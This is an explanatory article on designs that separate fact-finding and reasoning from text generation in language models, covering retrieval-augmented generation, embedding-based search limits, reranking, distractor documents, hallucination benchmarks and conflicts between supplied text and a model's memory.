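# Separating Fact-Finding and Reasoning from Text Generation in Language Models: Designs and Failures

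## What it means to separate fact-finding from writing, and why designers do it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. When a chatbot that runs on a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers a factual question without another program's help, the model has to recall the facts, reason about them and word the answer in a single computation. Separating fact-finding and reasoning from text generation means moving some of the recall or reasoning into another component, such as a document search, a database, a logic program or a second network. The language model then writes from what that component returns. Designers hope that its answers will then depend less on what merely sounds likely.

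### How a language model writes

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes the sequence so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating this step produces the whole answer. In symbols, the model gives a text of n tokens the probability

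P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that these factors are high on a very large collection of documents. The usual penalty for each token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The penalty depends only on the probability of the token that appears in the document, so it is calculated the same way for a line from a novel, a mistaken forum post and an encyclopedia entry.

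Predicting text well still requires many facts. A network that puts a high probability on "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" has stored that fact in some form, though not necessarily in any single place in its weights. Facts that a model holds implicitly in its weights are called parametric memory, and a model that answers from this memory alone, with no documents to consult, is answering closed-book. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) attributes two problems to storing facts and language skill in the same weights. A fact has to appear many times in training before the model recalls it reliably, and changing one fact without disturbing anything else is very hard.

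Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a minor nineteenth-century engineer whom the training documents mention twice. The model has processed so many birth dates that it reliably produces a day, month and year, but two mentions may be too few for it to learn the correct date. Some date is still the most probable continuation, and the finished sentence reads just like one giving Napoleon's birthday. The token probabilities may carry some trace of the difference, but the reader never sees them. A likely continuation can also be false because the documents repeat a popular error or because the world has changed since training ended. The result is commonly called a hallucination, which means a false statement presented as fact or a false claim that some source supports a statement.

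### How often models guess

A model can also write that it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, presents a closed-book test that measures how often a model does this separately from how much it has stored. The model gets short factual questions on 42 topics, with no documents or tools. The instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, and add that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second language model grades the responses. For a question asking for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

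The test's "hallucination rate" has an exact meaning that is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, not among all its answers. In the original 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. xAI's Grok 4 had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64%, so it gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions. By this test, the two models had stored the same amount of knowledge, but GPT-5 gave noticeably more false answers.

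Scores have since changed a lot. The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing its scores with the older ones, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Newer models came out within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

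The questions are deliberately hard, so 68% is not an estimate of everyday accuracy, but even the most accurate model on that leaderboard missed about a third of them. The 4% figure means that a model with no outside help can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, which weakens the case for extra components if the only aim is to stop guessing. However, declining does not supply the missing fact, so a user who needs the heating value of coal coke must still find it elsewhere.

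### Correct and grounded

When a system draws on outside sources, its claims can be judged for both correctness and grounding, and neither implies the other. A claim is correct if it is true, whatever source the system cites. It is grounded if the source that the system cites or received supports it.

For example, builders completed the Eiffel Tower in 1889. In a hypothetical set of three sources, an encyclopedia entry gives the right year, a brochure misprints it as 1899, and an article about the tower's paint gives no completion date.

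| Answer | Cited source | Correct | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Encyclopedia entry | Yes | Yes |
| 1889 | Article about the paint | Yes | No |
| 1899 | Brochure with the misprint | No | Yes |
| 1899 | Encyclopedia entry | No | No |

A correct but ungrounded answer typically comes from parametric memory, and the model attaches a citation that doesn't support it. The reader gets the right year and a useless reference. Checking answers against their sources won't catch the misprinted brochure's error, because the answer matches the source. Fixing that error requires better sources, whereas answering 1899 and citing the encyclopedia calls for a better writer or a check after writing. AA-Omniscience involves no sources, so its hallucination rate measures only whether answers are correct, not whether they are grounded.

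### Where a designer can divide the work

Designers have put the dividing line in at least six places.

- An external store of facts. A component that engineers call the retriever selects documents or database entries, and the language model, now in the role of generator, writes the answer with that material in its input. With documents as the store, this is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
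- A search plan. One component works out which facts the question requires, and in what order, before anything looks them up.
- A solver. The language model translates the problem into formal statements, and a theorem prover or a similar program derives the conclusion from them by fixed rules.
- A checker after writing. The generator produces a draft, and another component compares its claims with evidence and corrects or removes those that fail.
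- A separate reasoning network. One network works out what to convey in some internal form, and another turns it into sentences.
- A separate estimate of truth. A model computes how probable it is that a statement is true, as opposed to how probable it is that somebody would write it. For an old superstition the two numbers can lie far apart.

A designer can combine several of these. *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge* (Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi, 2026) describes a system that answers a question in four stages: a planner lists the facts to find, a search tool fetches web results, an extractor reduces them to short facts, and an aggregator writes the answer from those facts.

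### The arguments for dividing it

The most practical argument for separating fact-finding from writing is that it makes facts easier to update. When a company appoints a new chief executive, an editor can replace one entry in a database, and the next answer can use it. Making the same change in a model's weights means further training, which risks side effects on everything else the weights encode.

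An external store also lets readers check an answer's source, though this helps only if they do. They can open the document and judge whether it is reliable and supports the claim, whereas they can't look up a fact in a model's weights.

Kietkajornrit and colleagues stress that separation makes faults easier to locate. When one model decides what information it needs, fetches it and reasons over it, an engineer can't easily tell which step caused a wrong answer. With separate stages, the engineer can check a record of what each stage passed to the next and test each stage by itself.

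A smaller model may be enough if it doesn't have to store as many facts. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 382 million parameters to look facts up in a database, then had it write short biographies. A trusted reference source supported 32.7% of its statements, compared with 16.6% for a model of the same size trained on the same text without the database, and 35.1% for Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The comparison with Llama is loose because the small model was trained only on Wikipedia, while Llama was trained on much broader text. The result is evidence that a database can make up for a model's smaller size, but about two thirds of the statements from both the database model and Llama lacked support, so it doesn't show that either writes reliable biographies.

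Designers use solvers for reasoning because a solver's steps are sound, so anything it derives from true formal statements is also true. A language model that writes out an argument in prose offers no such guarantee, because it generates each step as a likely continuation of the text. The solver's guarantee doesn't cover its starting statements, so its conclusion can still be wrong if those statements are false or if the language model mistranslated the problem into logic.

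Finally, training objectives favour coherent, helpful and complete answers even when the necessary facts are missing, as Kietkajornrit and colleagues note. If a separate component judges truth, its developers can score it only on whether it judges correctly. How well this works depends on reliable labels for what is true, which developers may not have for disputed or obscure questions.

### What a boundary can lose

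The general objection to all six designs is that passing information between components can lose or distort it. A single network can still use whatever it has computed about the question while it writes, but in a divided system each component gets only what the previous one passed on. For example, a user's long, muddled question becomes a five-word search query, and a report full of qualifications becomes four passages or a database entry with one value.

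Format alone can cause problems. The planner that Kietkajornrit and colleagues trained sometimes produces a plan that the next program cannot parse, so they had to add a repair step that rewrites it into valid form. Zhao and colleagues store each fact as an entity, a relation and a value. This format suits a birthplace but not an explanation of why a treaty failed, and they acknowledge that ordinary document retrieval is better for long or unstructured material.

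The separation is also incomplete, because finding facts itself takes knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. A component that has never encountered an acronym will search for the wrong thing and retrieve documents on another subject, however good the library is. Problems like this lead some researchers to prefer end-to-end training, in which all the steps are trained together on the final result and designers don't fix the division of labour beforehand.

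### How errors multiply, and what abstention changes

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose a retriever finds the needed text for 90% of questions. When it does, the generator answers correctly 92% of the time. When it does not, the generator falls back on parametric memory, which is right 30% of the time. The share of correct answers is then

0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.828 + 0.030 = 0.858

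so the system gives 85.8% correct answers and 14.2% wrong ones. Both components look good by themselves, and the combination is worse than either. Of the wrong answers, 7.2 points come from questions where the right text lay in front of the generator, and 7 points from failed retrieval. A longer chain makes this worse. Four stages that each succeed 95% of the time, with no way to recover from an earlier failure, all succeed for only about 81% of questions.

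The generator's 92% must be measured on questions where the retriever succeeded. If the designer measures it on easier questions, the calculated total will be too high. With proper measurements, the designer can use the same formula to see which component is more worth improving. Raising the retriever from 90% to 95% lifts the total by only 3.1 points, to 88.9%, because the model would have answered some of those questions correctly from memory anyway. Raising the generator from 92% to 97% lifts it by 4.5 points, to 90.3%.

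If the system abstains (declines to answer) whenever retrieval fails, it loses the 3 points of answers it would have got right from memory and avoids the 7 points it would have got wrong.

| Policy when retrieval fails | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 85.8% | 14.2% | 0% |
| Abstain | 82.8% | 7.2% | 10% |
| Abstain, but detect only half of the failures | 84.3% | 10.7% | 5% |

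Whether a system should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). A test that counts only correct answers sets k to zero, so guessing always helps, and Jackson and colleagues criticise most existing benchmarks for this. Their index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets k to 1 and the threshold to 50%. Answers from memory are right only 30% of the time, so the system that abstains scores higher, at 75.6 against 71.6 for the one that guesses. If one wrong answer does as much harm as twenty right answers do good, the threshold rises to about 95%. This system's accuracy is below that even when it has the right text, so it should not answer at all.

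On the same figures, the hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience is 100% for the system that always answers, because it gives a wrong answer to every question it doesn't get right. The abstaining system doesn't get 17.2% of questions right but gives wrong answers to only 7.2%, so its rate is 7.2/17.2, or about 42%. The share of all questions answered wrongly has only halved, from 14.2% to 7.2%.

This assumes that the system can detect when retrieval has failed. A search nearly always returns something, and a page about another engineer with the same surname may look like a good result. The last row of the table shows a system that detects half its retrieval failures and answers the other half, getting 30% of those answers right, as before. It still answers 10.7% of all questions wrongly, so it loses half the benefit of abstaining.

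## Retrieve, then write: the 2020 retrieval-augmented generation system

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name RAG and a system that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers. The team, mostly from Facebook AI Research, split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each for the system to search.

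### Embeddings and similarity search

The retriever compares texts by their embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the texts. Lewis and colleagues took their retriever from an earlier system, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which uses 768 numbers per text. DPR has one network for passages, the document encoder, and another for questions, the query encoder. Its developers had trained both on questions paired with passages that contain the answers, so that a question's embedding lies close to those of the passages that answer it.

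The retriever measures closeness with the inner product, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If each text had only two numbers, a question at (2, 1) and a passage at (4, 2.4) would have an inner product of 2 × 4 + 1 × 2.4 = 10.4. A passage at (3, 4) would get 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. To turn these scores into probabilities, the retriever raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving about 60% and 40%.

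The passages stay the same between questions, so the system computes their embeddings once and keeps them in an index. For each new question, it computes one embedding and searches the index for the passages whose embeddings have the largest inner products with it. An approximate search method avoids comparing the question with all 21 million passages.

### From passages to an answer

The generator is BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters. It reads the question joined to one passage at a time. The probability of an answer y to a question x is then

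P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z (five or ten during training). P(z | x) is the retriever's probability for the passage given the question, and P(y | x, z) is the generator's probability for the answer given both. The formula is approximate because it leaves out the millions of passages that the retriever didn't return.

Lewis and colleagues built two versions. RAG-Sequence uses the formula as it stands, so each passage has to account for the whole answer. RAG-Token takes the sum over passages afresh for every token and multiplies the results:

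P(y | x) ≈ Π [ Σ P(z | x) · P(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]

Suppose a user asks for an engineer's place and year of birth. Passage A, with a retrieval probability of 60%, is about the right person and gives Lyon and 1832. Passage B, with 40%, is about a namesake and gives Metz and 1841. Treat the town and the year as one token each, and let the generator always give 0.9 to the value in the passage it is reading and 0.1 to the other one. The answer "Lyon, 1841", which neither passage supports, then gets these probabilities:

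RAG-Sequence: 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.090

RAG-Token: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.244

| Answer | Support | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, 1832 | Passage A | 49.0% | 33.6% |
| Metz, 1841 | Passage B | 33.0% | 17.6% |
| Lyon, 1841 | Neither | 9.0% | 24.4% |
| Metz, 1832 | Neither | 9.0% | 24.4% |

RAG-Token puts almost half its probability on answers that mix up two people. The same mixing is useful when the passages complement each other. Clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* often join two facts, and RAG-Token did better when Lewis and colleagues had the system write them. For a clue about Hemingway, it drew on one passage for *A Farewell to Arms* and another for *The Sun Also Rises*. Many later systems drop the sum and put the top few passages into the generator's input together.

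### Question-answering results in 2020

The main test used four sets of factual questions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, closed-book | 36.6% | – | 44.7% | – |
| DPR with answer extraction | 41.5% | 57.9% | 41.1% | 50.6% |
| RAG-Token | 44.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% | 50.0% |
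| RAG-Sequence | 44.5% | 56.8% | 45.2% | 52.2% |

In the table, DPR refers to the same retriever followed by a program that copies the answer from a passage. It scored higher than RAG on this version of TriviaQA. Google's T5 scored lower than RAG on Natural Questions, despite having 11 billion parameters, nearly 18 times as many as RAG's 626 million. RAG also helped with longer text. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* clues and judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs, compared with 7.1% for BART alone.

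The scores are of historical interest now, since current generators are far larger and don't need separate training for each set of questions. The experiments on what the system took from its documents remain more relevant.

### Swapping the index

To test whether new documents alone could update the system, Lewis and colleagues built another index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between that date and the date of the original index. Without further training, they asked the system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

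| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The answers clearly followed the documents, since changing the index would have made little difference if the generator had relied mainly on its own memory. The 12% may not come from memory, because a 2018 article often still names the previous office-holder. But around 30% of the answers were wrong even with the matching index, so replacing the documents updates what the system can find but doesn't guarantee that the system uses it. The test was also small, and an office-holder's name is about the easiest kind of fact to replace.

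### How partial the separation was

Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and the generator together on questions and their answers, without labels showing which passage was right. Training minimised −log P(y | x), the usual penalty for a language model. Because P(y | x) is a sum over passages, this penalty also trains the retriever. In the example above, if the query encoder shifts the question's embedding so that passage A's probability rises from 60% to 70%, the probability of the correct answer, "Lyon, 1832", rises from 49% to 57% and the penalty falls. The query encoder therefore learns to favour passages that help this generator.

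This joint training helped modestly, raising RAG-Sequence's score on the development questions of Natural Questions from 41.2% with a frozen retriever to 44.0% when the query encoder trained too. It could also fail, as in early experiments on tasks such as story writing, where the retriever began to return the same documents whatever the input and the generator learned to ignore them. The document encoder stayed fixed throughout because changing it would have meant recomputing the index. Keeping it fixed also made the index swap simple, since the same encoder could process another year's Wikipedia.

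The generator also kept its parametric memory. After it wrote the first word of a Hemingway title, its next words hardly depended on which passage it was reading, and BART could finish the title with no passage. On Natural Questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, while a program that only copies answers from passages would score zero on those cases. Some of these answers may have come from clues in the passages, but any that the generator supplied from memory were correct and ungrounded.

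The 11.8% is also well below the 30% assumed in the earlier arithmetic on abstention. If a system like this one could detect when retrieval had failed, it would lose few correct answers by declining to answer in those cases. Lewis and colleagues tried adding an empty passage that the system could choose when it retrieved nothing useful, but this didn't improve the results.

### How retrieval misses

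Some questions are too vague to search with. "What was the year-over-year revenue growth?" is clear to someone reading a company's annual report, but it could refer to thousands of reports. Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, used a set of financial questions whose creators had faced this problem. In a sample that experts checked, only 7.3% of the original questions had a single correct answer without the document. After a language model added details such as the company and year, 83.9% did.

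Questions with several parts fail differently, because the retriever may find some of the evidence and miss the rest. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on the synthetic records of a fictional company. In their smallest collection, a keyword search for five text chunks found at least one needed chunk for 94.7% of answerable questions, but all the needed chunks for only 56.4%. A generator that gets only part of the evidence may well write a fluent but incomplete answer.

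Cutting documents into passages can separate a fact from its subject. If a cut falls between the engineer's name and the sentence "He was born in Lyon", the second passage is a poor match for a search for the name. Wang and colleagues let neighbouring chunks overlap by 100 tokens, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tables are even harder, because "net income" and "2019" may sit in separate cells. Akarsu and colleagues had a language model classify 100 failed searches, and it attributed 73 to tables.

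A text can also be similar to a question without being relevant to it. A single embedding has to summarise the whole text, so a high similarity score can reflect general relatedness and miss the specific detail the question needs, as *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) points out. For example, a report on last year's budget closely resembles a question about this year's budget. Researchers use the word "distractor" for a document that resembles the needed one but doesn't answer the question. Wang and colleagues deliberately included 326 distractors, which covered the right subject but had the wrong version, date or decision. With these in the smallest collection, a system using embeddings scored 58.1 out of 100 for correct and complete answers, while one using keywords scored 74.7.

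### The limit on a fixed-size embedding

There is also a mathematical limit. Suppose a collection has n documents and each question should return k of them. There are C(n, k) possible sets of k documents, and to return a given set, some question embedding must score all its members above every other document. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that if every set is to be retrievable with a score gap of at least 2γ, the embedding needs d numbers, where

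d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof assumes that all embeddings have length 1. Questions that return different sets must then have embeddings at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, embeddings need at least 12 numbers for pairs of documents, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, and web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000.

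Weller and colleagues then built a test set called LIMIT. Its 50,000 short documents list things that invented people like, and its 1,000 questions ask who likes a particular thing, such as apples. Each question has exactly two right documents. These all come from the same set of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 documents. Recall is the share of the right documents that the search returns.

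| System | Recall in top 100 of 50,000 | Recall in top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several embeddings per text) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever (one embedding) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embeddings (one embedding) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (one embedding) | 4.8% | 19.0% |

The theorem doesn't explain why the models scored so poorly on such easy questions. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without any text, 12 numbers per document were enough for every pair of the 46 documents, while the models in the table had up to 4,096. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k · log n is enough to separate right from wrong documents about as well as any embedding could. For small k, then, a collection can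 grow enormously before it needs much longer embeddings.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced the practical problem to the query encoder. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known correct documents to compute a good embedding for each question. These embeddings reached at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets, while real query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. After further training on LIMIT, one encoder handled every training question perfectly but had a recall of 6.8% on new questions that drew on the same 46 documents.

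So a suitable question embedding usually exists, but the encoder fails to compute it from the question's words. Wikum and colleagues' method uses the answers to find the embedding, so it shows only that one exists. They also proved that for one artificial task, a small network could do the encoding perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find that network.

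One remedy is to keep an embedding for each token and match the question's tokens separately. With training, such a system reached 99.8% on new LIMIT questions. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections a single embedding would have to be exponentially large, while several embeddings of moderate size are enough. The drawback is that the index has to hold many embeddings for every document.

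### Keyword search, reranking and graph indexes

The keyword method in these tests, BM25, dates from the 1990s. It scores a document by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words and less to each repetition, and corrects for the document's length. When Lewis and colleagues substituted it for the trained retriever in 2020, RAG-Sequence's score on Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever on checking claims about named people and things. It does poorly when the question and the document use different words for the same thing. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in LIMIT's small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%.

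Since the two methods miss different documents, many systems now run both. A common way to combine the results is to score each document by adding 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears in. A document that comes third in both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317, and beats one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other, which scores 0.0307. Akarsu and colleagues used 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents to measure what combining the methods adds.

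| Method | Right document in top five |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 58.7% |
| Keywords (BM25) | 64.4% |
| Both combined | 69.5% |
| Both, with a generated summary added to each document | 71.7% |
| Both, then reranking of the top 50 | 81.6% |

A reranker processes the question and one candidate document together, so it can use details that are lost when the two are embedded separately. This is too slow for a whole collection, so it is applied only to the top 50 candidates. Reranking gave by far the largest gain here, 12 points. Rewriting the question helped less. Searching with three extra phrasings raised the embedding search score from 58.7% to 64.0%, still just below plain keyword search. Searching with an invented answer instead of the question lowered it to 54.4%, probably because the invented figures matched the wrong documents.

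Reranking doesn't always improve results. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) compared rerankers on 1,656 statements from research on the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. The score was the average of 1/rank for the right article, counting only the top ten. BM25 scored 0.593, and the two best rerankers added 0.057 and 0.114. A small general-purpose reranker made the ranking worse, in one case moving the right article from second place to 60th. Rerankers also can't recover what the initial search missed. In *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), the top 200 results from keyword search contained 78.8% of the needed chat excerpts, and the top 200 from embedding search contained 82.7%. The two lists together contained 88.5%, so no reranker could have found the other 11.5%.

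Graph indexes are meant for questions that require connecting several documents. Usually, a language model reads the whole collection in advance and extracts people, things and the relations between them, and the retriever then follows these links. In Wang and colleagues' tests, graph indexes brought no overall gain over keyword search. The best graph system, HippoRAG 2, scored 66.2 on the smallest collection, against 74.7 for the keyword method BM25, and 41.0 against 55.2 on 131,876 documents. Building the graph for the larger collection took 724 million tokens of language-model processing, while BM25 needed none. The company's questions are full of exact names, which favours keywords, so graphs may do better elsewhere. But BM25 still beat the graph systems when the researchers reworded the questions.

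Letting a language model search repeatedly with BM25 and read the results produced a larger gain. On 150 questions over the full 511,959 documents, this raised the score from 54.8 to 69.4 but used about 17 times as many tokens per question.

The gain in answer accuracy from better retrieval is less certain. When Akarsu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the top five documents from the combined search, it got 34.6% of the numerical answers right. With the correct document, it got 40.3%, a gain of under 6 points. The question set's creators, using other models, had found a gap of more than 30 points, from 41% with their best retriever to between 72% and 79% with the correct document. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain part of the disagreement. In both studies, though, more than a fifth of the answers were wrong even when the models had the correct document.

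## When the right document is found and the answer is still wrong

An experimenter can separate reading errors from search errors by controlling which documents the model receives. The AI company Seekr did this in a November 2026 study that tested two models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Sugue (2026) reported the results in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*.

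| What the model received | Llama correct | Qwen correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row counts only the questions that the model answered, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Most of the drop in that row occurred because the search selected the wrong statement. Search errors can't explain the difference between the first two rows, because the model had the correct statement in both. Seekr traced which source had shaped each answer and found that the models sometimes appeared to rely on a similar statement instead of the correct one.

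This mistake is easy to make with financial statements. They contain thousands of nearly identical numbers, and the year and units of a figure may appear only in a header some distance above it, as *Beyond Top-K* (2026) points out. A model can read the right row in the wrong year's table and return a real Treasury figure that doesn't answer the question asked.

The study is small. Llama lost eight correct answers out of 80 when the similar statements were added, and Qwen lost four. If extra documents were as likely to repair an answer as to spoil it, the probability that all four of Qwen's changes were for the worse would be one in 16, so its loss could well be random. The probability for Llama's eight is one in 256. Both results would be weaker if the extra documents also repaired some answers and spoiled as many others. Seekr also has a commercial interest in the problem. Ben Faircloth,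 who wrote the paper, leads its AI strategy and research, and Seekr's *Government Accelerate mission outcomes* (2025) advertises retrieval over document collections.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones can do much better. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested questions about long documents, with a retriever that supplied three pages. When those pages included all the needed ones, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the needed pages alone. When a needed page was missing, they lost 35 to 39 points. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points even with every needed page, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The test was fairly mild, however, because the input contained at most two unneeded pages.

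### Distractors

Experiments on models from 2023 had already shown that distractors do harm. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeated some of these experiments with Llama 2 and MPT, and a single distractor sharply reduced accuracy even though the right document was present. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of distractor harm newer models most, using 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks.

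One question concerns the record for Album of the Year wins. An outdated page names two people who were tied for it before February 2024. A newer page gives the record among artists only, which is true but answers a narrower question. Hu and colleagues also put new dates on outdated pages and had a language model write false versions of the correct evidence. One false version credits another person with six wins. They kept the amount of distracting text similar across the settings.

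| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini correct | Qwen3.8-27B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Needed evidence only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With redated and false pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

A model can avoid outdated pages by choosing the newest one, but this fails when the newest page answers a different question. The models Hu and colleagues tested also relied heavily on the pages' dates and web addresses. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated pages, without changing their text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of the correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

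The bottom row may overstate the models' weakness, because a false page with no visible address can be hard for anyone to reject. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could still identify the correct answer in all of them, but some of the other 114 may be ambiguous. This controlled test excluded the larger models because of cost.

Hu and colleagues tested larger models with live web search, where GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6%. To diagnose a failure, they reran the model with only the needed evidence. If it succeeded, they added the other search results back, and if it then failed, they counted the error as distraction. Errors made after retrieval were the main problem for these two models, and most of those came from distraction.

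In *VELD-QA*, by contrast, missing pages accounted for 63% of GPT-5.4's loss. The difference may come from the documents, since web pages about changing facts contradict each other more often than pages of the same report. Designers therefore have to measure how errors divide between search and reading on the documents their system will use.

### Relevant text that doesn't contain the answer

A retriever can also return text that is true and on the right subject but not enough to answer the question. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of the passages from a commercial web search engine lacked the answer.

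*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when such a passage suggests a wrong answer. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, while the passage correctly gives the wage for the same date in 2016. A matching false passage gives the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015. The 959 questions have five options, including "insufficient information". The team tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and looked at the questions each model had answered correctly without a passage.

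| Passage supplied | Chose the wrong answer it suggests |
|---|---|
| True, but about another year, place or entity | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True, but about another year, place or entity, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

A true sentence about the wrong year, place or entity led models to replace a correct answer with a wrong one nearly a third of the time. The average falls to 20.6% without OLMo-2-13B, which was misled 72.8% of the time. Adding the correct passage almost eliminated these errors, probably because the two passages don't contradict each other and the model only has to pick the one that fits the question.

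Wang, Chu and colleagues also asked the models separately whether each passage applied to the question. When a passage was true but about something else, the models correctly classified it as not applicable only 62.4% of the time. Even when a model classified such a passage correctly, it chose the wrong answer the passage suggested in 20.3% of cases. A sufficiency check can therefore be correct without changing the generator's answer, unless the system removes the passage or blocks the answer. The models answered without reasoning first, and larger models that do reason may be harder to mislead.

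### When memory and the document disagree

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the supplied text and a model's parametric memory. The model can err by following a false document over a correct memory, or a false memory over a correct document. Early experiments gave conflicting results about which source models follow. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts a 2021 study, in which models ignored the document about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed it about 96% of the time. The 2021 researchers had replaced a name in an existing passage, so the remaining details still pointed to the original answer. The 2024 researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

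Recent models follow even a single false sentence. Jeripity Venkata took 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and put a sentence with a wrong answer before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. A model may take a statement placed before a question as a premise that the user wants it to accept, so these figures don't measure gullibility alone. When the instructions asked for the model's own knowledge, the five models tested followed the false sentence in 6% to 71% of cases.

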